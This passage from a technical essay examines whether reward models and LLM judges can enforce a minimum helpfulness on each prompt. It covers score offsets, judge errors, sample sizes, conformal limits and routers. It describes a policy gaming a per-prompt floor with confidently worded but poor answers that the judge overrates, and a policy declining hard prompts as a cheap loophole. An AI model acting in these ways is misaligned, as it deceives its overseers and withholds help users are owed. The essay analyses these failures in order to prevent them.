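Systematic errors can cancel out too. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain in two kinds of weather. If it rains on 20% of days in one and 40% in the other, the forecasts can look accurate overall although they are wrong in both. A judge that overrates answers to hard prompts and underrates answers to easy ones can look accurate in the same way.

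### The offset in Bradley–Terry scores

A reward model's scores contain an arbitrary constant, which can differ from one prompt to the next. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Now add to every score an amount a(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response:

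σ([r(x, y₁) + a(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + a(x)])
= σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The offset doesn't change any comparison probability, so it doesn't change the training loss, which depends only on those probabilities. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that it also leaves accuracy unchanged on benchmarks that compare responses to the same prompt. A reward model could therefore rank every such pair correctly and still have arbitrary score levels.

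| Prompt | Score of good answer | Score of bad answer | Probability of preferring the good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 1.2 | −0.8 | 88% |
| Tax question | 4.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

In this example, a threshold of 1.5 rejects both recipe answers and accepts both tax answers.

The offset matters little under an average floor. It shifts the average by the same amount for every policy, so an operator can cancel it by setting b relative to an existing model's average on the same prompts. It also doesn't change which response maximizes λq − c, because it raises the score of every response to a prompt equally.

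The unit of the scores is also questionable. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that the Bradley-Terry model follows if annotators' errors have the same spread on every prompt. A score gap of 2 then means that 88% of annotators prefer the higher-scoring response. The gap measures how much annotators agree, not how much more useful that response is. A response can score much higher because it avoids a small mistake that almost every annotator notices.

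In practice, the levels aren't completely arbitrary. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, averaged the scores of 32 responses to each prompt. With one reward model, a simple predictor given only the prompt explained 46 to 59% of the variation in these averages. They suggest that reward models may learn a single scale because they train on many prompts with few responses to each. But a predictable score can still include a prompt-specific offset.

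Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores on HelpSteer2, a set of responses rated by humans, but almost none of the variation in the human ratings. For each model, they also set a score threshold that kept 30% of the responses to half of the prompts in an older set, HelpSteer. The thresholds kept 26 to 35% of the responses to the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46 to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect better responses in HelpSteer2, since the two sets drew their responses from different sources.

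A threshold set for one reward model also can't be reused for another. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the same measure of bias, computed from raw scores, was 26.975 for one model and 0.002 for another, largely because the two models score on different scales.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

One remedy is to have annotators compare responses to different prompts. The offsets then no longer cancel, because the preference probability depends on a(x₁) − a(x₂). Enough of these comparisons would determine every offset up to a single constant shared by all prompts.

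Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. They prove that, under certain assumptions, annotators would label more pairs correctly if the prompts differed, because the differences in quality would be larger on average. But they assume that an annotator's accuracy depends only on how much the two responses differ in quality. This is doubtful when an annotator compares a sonnet with a tax calculation, because the annotator must first decide what it means for them to be equally good.

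Developers can also train on ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models to match each prompt's average score to its average human rating, and selected the 30% of responses with the highest scores. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the selected responses had an average human rating 0.12 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than when training ignored the prompt averages. The model ranked slightly fewer pairs correctly within a prompt (75.3% compared with 76.1%), so it would have scored lower on the usual accuracy benchmark even though it selected better responses. Training on ratings assumes that people use the scale in the same way for every prompt.

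### Scoring against a reference answer

A designer can instead subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, which cancels the offset. The floor becomes:

E[r(x, y)] − r(x, y_ref) ≥ m

where m is the required margin, which may be negative. Like a floor set at an existing model's quality, this one promises little if the reference answer is bad. If the references are the short answers in the worked example and the policy must come within 0.05 of their true quality, it may score 0.85 on easy prompts and only 0.15 on hard ones.

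With thorough reference answers, the floor on hard prompts would be 0.75, but the operator would have to pay for a thorough answer to each prompt just to set the floor. An expensive model may also fail on the same prompts as the cheaper one.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how subtracting reference scores changes which responses are selected. For each HelpSteer prompt, two small models wrote 12 reference responses, and the researchers subtracted the average score of those responses from each candidate's score. They again kept the top 30%, or 454 responses. Across the six reward models, the subtraction lowered the average human rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and 28 to 91 more of them came from the third of prompts whose candidates had the lowest ratings. The raw score levels therefore contained some useful information about quality, although Bradley–Terry training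 doesn't guarantee this.

### Ranking within a prompt's own responses

Another relative measure is the percentage of a reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower than the new response. Neither the offset nor any stretching of the scale changes this percentile, so it only requires the reward model to rank responses to each prompt correctly. But a response can have a high percentile and still be bad if the reference responses are all bad. If the reference policy's responses to a hard prompt range in quality from 0.10 to 0.30, a response that beats 90% of them has a quality of at most 0.30.

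Judges can also be poor at ranking responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. It gave about two thirds of pairs the same score. Choosing the response it scored highest achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

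Asking the judge to compare two responses directly worked better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 61%, although 500 very easy pairs inflated both the 21% and the 61%. Direct comparison therefore suits a relative floor, but it doesn't show whether either response is good enough.

### Rubrics and checkable answers

A rubric lists criteria or describes what each grade requires, so a response's grade doesn't depend on how other responses did. A rubric floor might require a grade of at least 4 out of 5 on every prompt. This assumes that the criteria cover what matters for each prompt and that the judge applies them equally strictly across prompts.

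A judge may be stricter on some criteria than on others. In *RewardVerse* (2026), a judge that graded videos against a rubric gave higher scores than people did on 15 of 16 criteria. Its scores were 0.77 points higher on average, but 1.68 higher on pacing and 0.23 lower on rhythm, so subtracting one constant from every score would not correct the differences.

Using several judges has limited benefit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models that return only probabilities for the permitted grades. On graded criteria, the two kinds agreed more with each other than with human labels. Letting one kind decide the cases where the other was unsure improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share.

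Checkable answers avoid most of these problems because a score of 1 means "correct" on every prompt. A judge given the right answer can be very accurate if that answer is short. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), such a judge agreed with a rule-based checker on 99.3% of about 70,000 answers to mathematics questions.

Longer answers are harder to check for correctness, which is itself only part of helpfulness. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an automated judge graded answers to legal questions against official ones and agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time. It rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, sometimes because a correct answer lacked detail.

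If there is no answer to check against, an operator can calibrate a judge model on labelled examples, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor (*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, 2026) did this with their company's 26-billion-parameter judge by fitting two parameters to 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems. The calibration carried over only partly to other subjects. On Python programming tasks, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 14 points, and refitting the parameters on 100 labelled programming answers reduced it to 9. Calibration is also measured over a pool of answers, so it doesn't show that the scores are right for any particular prompt.

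### Errors on hard prompts

Judges tend to be less reliable on hard prompts, which a per-prompt floor is meant to protect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems without seeing the correct answers. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. Judges accepted correct answers less often as problems got harder, but their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend. Wrong answers from stronger models were also harder to detect.

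Agnihotri and Kapoor found a related pattern when they used their judge to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Across all the training problems, the judge's average score was 4 to 6 points below the model's true accuracy. In a separate run on only hard problems, the judge's average was 28%, against a true accuracy of 17%. An operator who checked only the first result would conclude that the judge was slightly strict and miss that it was too lenient on hard problems.

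On those hard problems, the judge accepted 65% of correct answers and 9 to 10% of wrong ones. Since 83% of the answers were wrong, about two in five of the answers it accepted must have been wrong.

These error rates also distort the estimate for a single prompt. If a judge accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, a prompt with true success rate p appears to have a success rate of:

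tp + f(1 − p)

With t = 0.65 and f = 0.10, a model that always answers a prompt correctly has a measured success rate of 0.65 on it, which is below a floor of 0.75. An operator who knows t and f can solve for p. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses known limits on rates like t and f to correct estimates for a whole dataset, or for parts of it where the judge's accuracy differs.

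Quality is much harder to measure on one prompt than on average, because the prompt's t and f may be very different from the average values. A judge that is mistaken about the right answer may reject every correct response to that prompt. Zhou and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for correct answers varied more among hard problems than among easy ones.

### Training towards overrated responses

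The errors described so far exist even if the policy never changes, but training can make them worse because it favours responses with high scores, even when those scores are wrong. Suppose one in a hundred short answers to a hard prompt is written so confidently that the reward model scores it at 0.80, although its true quality is 0.20. Before training, this raises the estimated quality of short answers only from 0.200 to 0.206. But if the floor is 0.75, the policy can meet it by writing either thorough answers at a cost of 41 or confident short ones at a cost of 1. Minimizing cost leads the policy to write the confident short answers, so true quality stays at 0.20.

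An average floor also rewards overrated responses, but real improvements on other prompts can often meet it. A per-prompt floor puts the most pressure on prompts where real improvement is hard. If the model can't answer a prompt well, only an overrated response will clear the floor, and the prompt's multiplier keeps rising until the model produces one. Relaxing the floor limits this pressure. On easy prompts, a per-prompt floor can be safer than maximizing reward, because training no longer rewards a higher score once the prompt clears its floor.

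Benchmarks may not reveal the problem in advance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model's accuracy on benchmark responses can be misleading if the policy's own responses are very different. In the example, confident short answers are rare until training makes them common.

Exploitation isn't inevitable, at least in short runs. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no sign of it in 100 training steps, and the share of wrong answers that their judge accepted didn't rise in 50 steps on hard problems. Neither run used a per-prompt floor.

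An operator can exploit a judge's errors without training the model. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers at random, and a system keeps generating responses until the judge accepts one. If the model can't answer a prompt correctly, the judge will still accept a wrong answer within ten attempts about 65% of the time.

Some judge errors are random. In *OSReward* (2026), which tested judges of models that operate computers, rerunning a judge on the same inputs changed 6 to 9% of its verdicts, though its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

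### How many responses it takes

Even a perfect judge needs many responses to establish how often the policy fails on one prompt. If the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of n successes in a row is 0.95ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, that chance has to be 5% or less:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The operator therefore needs 59 successes in a row. A limit of 10% requires 29, and a limit of 1% requires 299. These figures are for a test of fixed length. They are far lower than those for Mohandas's method because that method uses a looser bound and can stop at any point.

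The test also rejects many good prompts. A prompt with a true failure rate of 1% produces 59 responses without a failure only 55% of the time. To allow one failure, an operator needs 93 responses.

If an operator draws 59 prompts at random from all traffic, generates one response to each and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the overall failure rate is at most 5%. Testing 10,000 prompts separately, with 59 responses each, takes 590,000 responses. Even then, if every prompt had a failure rate of just over 5%, nearly 500 would pass by chance. To be 95% confident that no such prompt passes, the operator needs 238 responses without a failure on each prompt, or 2.38 million responses in total.

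Training usually relies on few responses per prompt. PALU shortens reasoning on questions the model answers reliably, which it defines as at least seven correct answers out of eight. A question that the model solves 70% of the time passes this check 26% of the time, and one that it solves 90% of the time fails it 19% of the time. Even the 64 responses per problem that Zhou and colleagues used leave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points when the true success rate is 75%.

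Sampling more responses reduces sampling error but not a judge's systematic errors. If the judge treats a wrong answer as correct, it may accept the same mistake 59 times. A judge can also reject correct answers, as the legal judge did 15% of the time on average. If a judge made such rejections independently at that rate, a model that was always right would get 59 acceptances in a row about once in 15,000 tries.

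In a running service, the operator would also have to generate and judge 59 responses before answering a prompt. At the illustrative price of 1.5 cents per response from a leading model, generating them would cost about 89 cents, plus the cost of judging them. Pooling similar prompts would spread that cost, but it would only give an average for the group.

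## What can be promised for a prompt not seen before

A promise that a policy meets a helpfulness floor on every prompt can mean that it does so on every training prompt, on most prompts that users send later, or on the specific prompt a user has just sent. Developers can check the training prompts directly. Statistical theory supports a promise about most new prompts if they come from the same traffic as the training prompts. It supports almost no promise about a single new prompt unless the operator makes further assumptions or tests the model on that prompt.

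Hounie and colleagues train with a floor on every prompt, which gives each training example its own multiplier. A new prompt has none, so the quality of the response depends on how well the model generalizes from its training prompts. A model can meet every training floor by memorizing the right responses, so meeting them doesn't guarantee that it will generalize.

### From training prompts to most new prompts

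Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, worked out when constraints that hold on training data also hold on new data. By their definition, a learning method succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − κ, it returns a model that comes close to the best achievable objective and meets the constraint on all but a share δ of new inputs. They prove that this takes about

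N ≥ C · (d + ln(1/κ)) / δ²

training examples. Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of models can fit, and C is a constant that the theorem leaves open. Learning without constraints needs the same order of data. Halving the share of failures takes about four times as many examples.

A simpler case shows where such bounds come from. Suppose a developer has K fixed models and keeps one that meets the floor on all n training prompts. A model that fails on more than a share δ of traffic passes all n with probability at most (1 − δ)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one such model passes is at most K(1 − δ)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the chosen model fails on no more than 1% of traffic, the developer needs 1,673 prompts if there are a million models and 299 if there is only one.

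This kind of bound is useless in practice for language models. A network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, so the same formula requires nearly 8 trillion prompts. Real networks usually generalize far better than the bound guarantees, but it doesn't show by how much. A developer can get a usable figure by setting aside fresh prompts until training is over. Only one model then needs testing, so 299 random prompts without a failure show that at most 1% of traffic fails, assuming the developer can tell whether a prompt has met its floor.

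Chamon and Ribeiro tested a constraint on every input in a small network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The constraint required the prediction to stay nearly the same if the person's recorded gender changed. Without it, about 8% of predictions on test data changed. With it, the network was insensitive to gender on more than 99% of the test data. They acknowledge that removing gender from the data would also work in such a simple case.

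A helpfulness floor on every training prompt becomes, in effect, a chance constraint on new prompts, meaning the model must meet the floor on all but a small share of them. This is a much weaker guarantee. If one prompt in 200 is hard and the floor may be missed on 1% of prompts, the model can fail on every hard prompt and still satisfy the constraint.

### Rare prompts and the real cost of a floor

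Rare prompts also make it hard to know how much a floor will worsen the objective. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a problem unrelated to language, which is to choose a number θ as close to 1 as possible, subject to θ ≤ x for every x that can occur between 0 and 1. The right answer is 0, because x can come arbitrarily close to 0. Someone with only a sample will choose the smallest x in it, which may be well above 0.

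If x is uniformly distributed, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If values near zero are extremely rare, the error can shrink only as 1/ln N, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves it. Similarly, a few very hard prompts may determine how much must be given up to meet a floor on helpfulness, and a training set without them makes that amount look smaller than it is.

Large multipliers are the warning sign, because they belong to prompts that affect the solution strongly but seldom appear. Boero and colleagues therefore cap every multiplier at a value γ, which is equivalent to adding a penalty of γ per unit of shortfall. In the worked example, raising quality on hard prompts worsens the objective by about 67 per unit. A cap of 60 leaves quality at 0.20 on every hard prompt, while a cap of 70 raises it to the floor on all of them. The quadratic penalty described earlier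 lets quality fall partly short of the floor on prompts where raising it would worsen the objective a lot, whereas this linear penalty enforces a floor either fully or not at all.

One test of the method used a classifier that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a programming task. Most training examples came from one benchmark, MBPP, and far fewer from another, HumanEval. Compared with ordinary training, the capped version improved accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0% and reduced it on MBPP by 0.7%. Without the cap, nearly every test example had a loss below 1.5. This is a weak limit, since a loss of 1.5 means the classifier gave the right answer a probability of only 22%.

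### Certifying the tail from a test sample

An operator can also use a test sample to bound the quality of the worst-served prompts. If the operator scores 1,000 random prompts, it can be 95% confident that at most 5% of all traffic scores below the 39th-lowest result. The 50th-lowest would be the natural estimate of the 5% cutoff, but using the 39th allows for an unlucky sample.

CVaR takes more data because it depends on how bad the worst cases are. With 1,000 prompts, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives 95% confidence that the true share of prompts below any score exceeds the observed share by at most 3.9 percentage points. If the worst 10% of the sample average 0.80, and the operator cautiously assumes that the extra 3.9% of prompts all score zero, it can certify an average of only about 0.49 for the worst 10% of traffic. With 10,000 prompts the figure is 0.70, and certifying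 0.75 takes about 38,000. Bounds designed for the tail can be tighter.

Prompt Risk Control, a framework that Thomas Zollo and colleagues published in 2023, uses bounds on quantiles and CVaR to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every request. It keeps only the candidates whose bound meets the developer's requirement. Testing more candidates raises the chance that one passes by luck, so each bound needs a higher confidence level. For 20 bounds to all hold with 95% confidence, a simple correction requires 99.75% confidence in each.

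All these bounds apply to traffic that resembles the test sample. They don't identify the prompts in the tail, so a user can't use them to tell whether a particular answer is one of the bad ones.

### Why one particular prompt is different

An operator could promise a minimum quality for a single answer by predicting its quality and subtracting a safety margin. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, sets the margin from past errors. Suppose the operator predicts the quality of 99 responses to random prompts, grades them, and records how much each prediction exceeded the grade. The margin is the 90th-smallest of these overestimates. The next overestimate is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is at least a 90% chance that the next response is at least as good as its prediction minus the margin.

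This works for any predictor, however poor, but the 90% is an average over prompts. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate the problem with a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients but might never be right for patients under 25. Each patient would want the 95% to apply to people like them.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved a version of an earlier result by Lei and Wasserman that rules out a useful guarantee of this kind under four premises:

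- The method has only a finite sample.
- It assumes nothing about how outcomes vary from one input to another.
- The guarantee must hold at essentially every input.
- The input in question has probability zero, so it never appears in the sample.

Each text prompt has some positive probability, so the last premise doesn't strictly hold for language models, but the proof idea still works for rare prompts. Suppose a prompt x makes up one millionth of traffic, and a method uses 1,000 graded responses to promise a minimum quality with 90% reliability on every prompt. In a second world that is identical except that every response to x scores zero, the method may promise more than zero for x at most 10% of the time.

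The chance that the 1,000 responses include one to x is at most 0.1%. If they don't include one, the data are the same in both worlds, and so are the promises. Even if the model answers x perfectly, the method can therefore promise more than zero at most 10.1% of the time. An operator could do about as well by promising nothing for a random 90% of requests and a perfect answer for the rest.

Promising an average outcome instead of a single one doesn't help. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the mean or median outcome at a given input, and Q(x) is the mean outcome at x.

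An operator can avoid the result by giving up one of its premises. If many users send the same prompt, past responses to it are direct evidence, and Vovk notes that a method using only those responses can be both valid and precise. The operator can also assume that similar prompts get responses of similar quality. That is often reasonable, but a small change in wording can turn an easy question into a hard one.

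Another option is to generate several responses to the new prompt x and check them, as Mohandas does. This supplies data about x itself, so the theorem no longer applies. But the operator then has to know how often the checker is wrong on x, and evidence from other prompts can't guarantee that either.

### Why asking for every large group hardly helps

Instead of 95% reliability on each prompt, an operator could ask for the weaker guarantee of 95% reliability on every group of prompts that makes up at least 10% of traffic, however the group is defined. Barber and colleagues show that a crude method achieves this, which is to ensure that the promises fail on at most 0.5% of all requests. Even if every failure fell in the same tenth of traffic, the failure rate there would be only 5%.

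They also prove that no method can do essentially better. The difficulty is that "every group" includes groups nobody would think of. Suppose each prompt has a 2% chance of getting a bad answer. A promise of a good answer would then be 98% reliable for everyone. But if few prompts repeat, the data look the same as they would if all the bad answers came from one tenth of prompts, where the failure rate would be 20%. A method that has to allow for that possibility can't promise a good answer.

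The proof makes the idea exact by replacing real traffic with a very long list of past cases, each with a different input. The inputs on this list that had bad outcomes form a group like any other. A small sample from the list is practically indistinguishable from a sample of real traffic, so the guarantee has to cover that group too, even if its outcomes were bad only by chance.

### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

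If the operator names the groups beforehand, useful guarantees become possible again. The simplest method calibrates each group using only past cases from that group. Vovk tested this on a filter that labels messages as ordinary email or spam. The filter can return one label, both or neither, and it makes an error if the right label is missing. The target error rate was 5%, and the table gives averages over eight random splits of 4,601 messages.

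| Calibration | Errors on email | Errors on spam | Both labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages together | 3.64% | 9.06% | 0.41% |
| Each category separately | 5.10% | 5.15% | 1.15% |

Separate calibration evened out the errors but made the filter noncommittal slightly more often. It evens out errors only across the categories the operator chooses. When all messages were calibrated together, the error rate was 6.70% on messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% on those with many, a difference few people would have thought to check.

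Vovk suggests at least about 100 calibration examples for a typical category. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 categories, which would require about 100,000 graded responses.

Barber and colleagues handle overlapping groups by computing a bound for every sufficiently large group that contains the new case and using the most cautious one. If the bound is 0.70 for all traffic, 0.60 for Portuguese and 0.50 for medical questions, a medical question in Portuguese gets 0.50. Results for Portuguese medical questions may still fall below 0.50 unless the operator also lists them as a group.

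The groups can also consist of similar prompts. Operators often represent a prompt by an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. A group could then be every prompt within some distance of a point. Barber and colleagues' guarantee of nearly optimal bounds requires the VC dimension of the groups to be small compared with sn/ln²n, where s is the smallest group's share of traffic and n is the number of calibration examples. For an embedding of 768 numbers, the VC dimension is 769. If s is 10%, the two quantities are equal at about 1.6 million examples, so the guarantee requires many more than that.

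*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a more flexible condition, from work by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès among others:

E[h(X) · (1{promise kept} − 0.9)] = 0

The bracket equals 1 − 0.9 if the promise holds and 0 − 0.9 if it fails. If h is 1 for prompts in some group and 0 elsewhere, the condition means promises for that group hold exactly 90% of the time. The operator can choose several functions h, for overlapping groups or for features that vary gradually, such as prompt length. Requiring the condition for every possible h would bring back the guarantee for individual prompts, which is impossible.

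A valid bound also can't improve answers unless an operator acts on it, for example by using the cheap model only when its bound meets the floor. This selection can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the bounds are too high on 5% of all requests and the cheap model gets half of the traffic. If all the mistaken bounds fall in that half, 10% of the bounds there are wrong. If the cheap model gets only a fifth, the figure could be 25%. To rule this out, the operator would have to calibrate on the requests the cheap model receives.

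### Routers that enforce quality in use

Routers apply their rules to each new prompt as it arrives, which can make the resulting guarantees look more individual than they are.

*IPR* (Feng, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that Amazon offers on its Bedrock platform. A small model reads the prompt and predicts the quality, from 0 to 1, of each candidate model's response. The user sets a tolerance τ, and the router picks the cheapest model whose predicted quality is at least (1 − τ) times the highest prediction for that prompt.

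Suppose τ is 0.1. If the strong model's predicted quality is 0.80 and the cheap one's is 0.74, the threshold is 0.72 and the router sends the prompt to the cheap model. It does the same if the predictions are 0.30 and 0.28, because the threshold is then 0.27. The rule limits how much quality the user loses by not getting the best model, but it sets no minimum quality. The best model always passes, so the router always picks a model, even when all the predictions are low.

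The predictions are also imprecise. For the Claude family, the version that Feng and colleagues selected had a mean absolute error of 0.095. The permitted loss in the example with 0.80 was 0.08, which is smaller than that average error.

On test prompts, this router matched the strongest model's quality at 43.9% lower cost. With a 5% loss in quality, it cut costs by 73% and sent 83% of prompts to the cheaper models. Both quality figures are averages, although the router chooses a model for each prompt separately.

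*Robust Batch-Level Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that assigns a whole batch of requests at once, maximizing average predicted quality within a budget and each model's capacity. To account for prediction errors, a robust version replaces each prediction with the lower end of an interval that should contain the true quality. If one model's predicted quality is 0.85 but could be as low as 0.55, and another's is 0.80 but could be as low as 0.70, the robust version ranks the second higher.

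This raised accuracy by 1 to 14%, depending on how the router made its predictions. It discourages choosing models whose performance is uncertain, but the objective is still the batch average. Because the requests in a batch share a budget, a hard request may get the strong model if the others are easy but not if they are harder. The intervals don't guarantee a result for each prompt either. If each lower end holds 95% of the time, about five requests in a batch of 100 will fall below it.

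For each prompt, an operator could admit only models whose lower end reaches the floor. This rule would sometimes leave no model to choose, but the operator would at least know which prompts need a better option.

PROTEUS, by Bhatti and colleagues, takes an accuracy target with each request, so an operator can set 90% for premium customers and 86% for others. On the RouterBench benchmark, the economy tier averaged 88.8% accuracy at $0.20 per thousand requests and the premium tier 91.3% at $0.50. The target applies to average accuracy, so a premium customer's request can still go to a cheap model, and the 91.3% was not measured on that customer's own mix of questions.

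The multiplier that enforced the target in training stays fixed when the router is in use, so it doesn't adjust if accuracy falls. When Bhatti and colleagues varied the target during sessions of 1,000 requests, the router met it 77% of the time on RouterBench and 82 to 86% on the other benchmark, SPROUT. Some of the RouterBench misses were unavoidable, because the targets went as high as 95% and even always choosing the best model for each question would reach only 91.4%.

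| Router | What it checks for each request | Level at which the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| IPR (Feng and colleagues) | Predicted quality relative to the best available model | Average over test prompts |
| Robust batch routing (Markovic-Voronov and colleagues) | Lower end of predicted quality, traded off within the batch | Average over test prompts |
| PROTEUS (Bhatti and colleagues) | Predicted accuracy, given the target | Average at each target |

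### Passing a request on, or saying that the model can't do it

On RouterBench, even the best possible router would lose 8.6% of the available score, because no model in the pool answers some questions well. If an operator owes every user a minimum level of help, it needs another way to meet that duty, such as passing the request to a stronger model or a person, or telling the user that the task is beyond the model.

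Escalation works only as well as the check that triggers it. In the worked example, every prompt first gets a short answer. A checker then flags 80% of the bad answers to hard prompts and, by mistake, 10% of the good answers to easy ones, and the flagged prompts get thorough answers. Total resource use is 4.64 per prompt, and 2% of traffic stays at 0.20. Giving every hard prompt a thorough answer from the start would use 5.0. Escalation uses less only because the checker misses some bad answers to hard prompts. If it caught them all, with the same false alarms, it would use 5.46.

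People can handle some requests that no model can, but only a limited number of them. If 5% of a million daily requests each needed ten minutes of a person's time, the operator would need more than a thousand people working eight-hour days. Escalating requests to people is more realistic when such requests are rare or mistakes have very serious consequences.

It is much easier for a model to admit that it can't do a task than to do it. The admission doesn't solve the user's problem, but the user can look for help elsewhere instead of relying on a bad answer. Developers can train models to admit this, but setting a minimum requirement for every example doesn't guarantee an improvement. In the tool-calling experiment by Hounie and colleagues, one model recognized requests it couldn't fulfil less reliably with such a requirement than with an average constraint.

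Always accepting such a statement would create a loophole. In the worked example, if declining costs 1 and counts as meeting the floor, the cheapest policy declines every hard prompt, even though thorough answers would have reached 0.80. The operator should therefore accept a refusal only if the best option it is prepared to offer would also miss the floor. It can check this by running that option on a random sample of the declined prompts. If the option misses the floor on all 59 prompts in a sample of 59, the operator can be 95% confident that at most 5% of refusals were unnecessary. It should repeat the check for different groups of users, since Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that a model's refusals can depend on who is asking.

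"I can't do this" is false if the model could do it with 40 times the computing time. The honest statement is that the quick answer may be unreliable and that a better one would take longer or cost more. The user can then decide whether to request the better answer.
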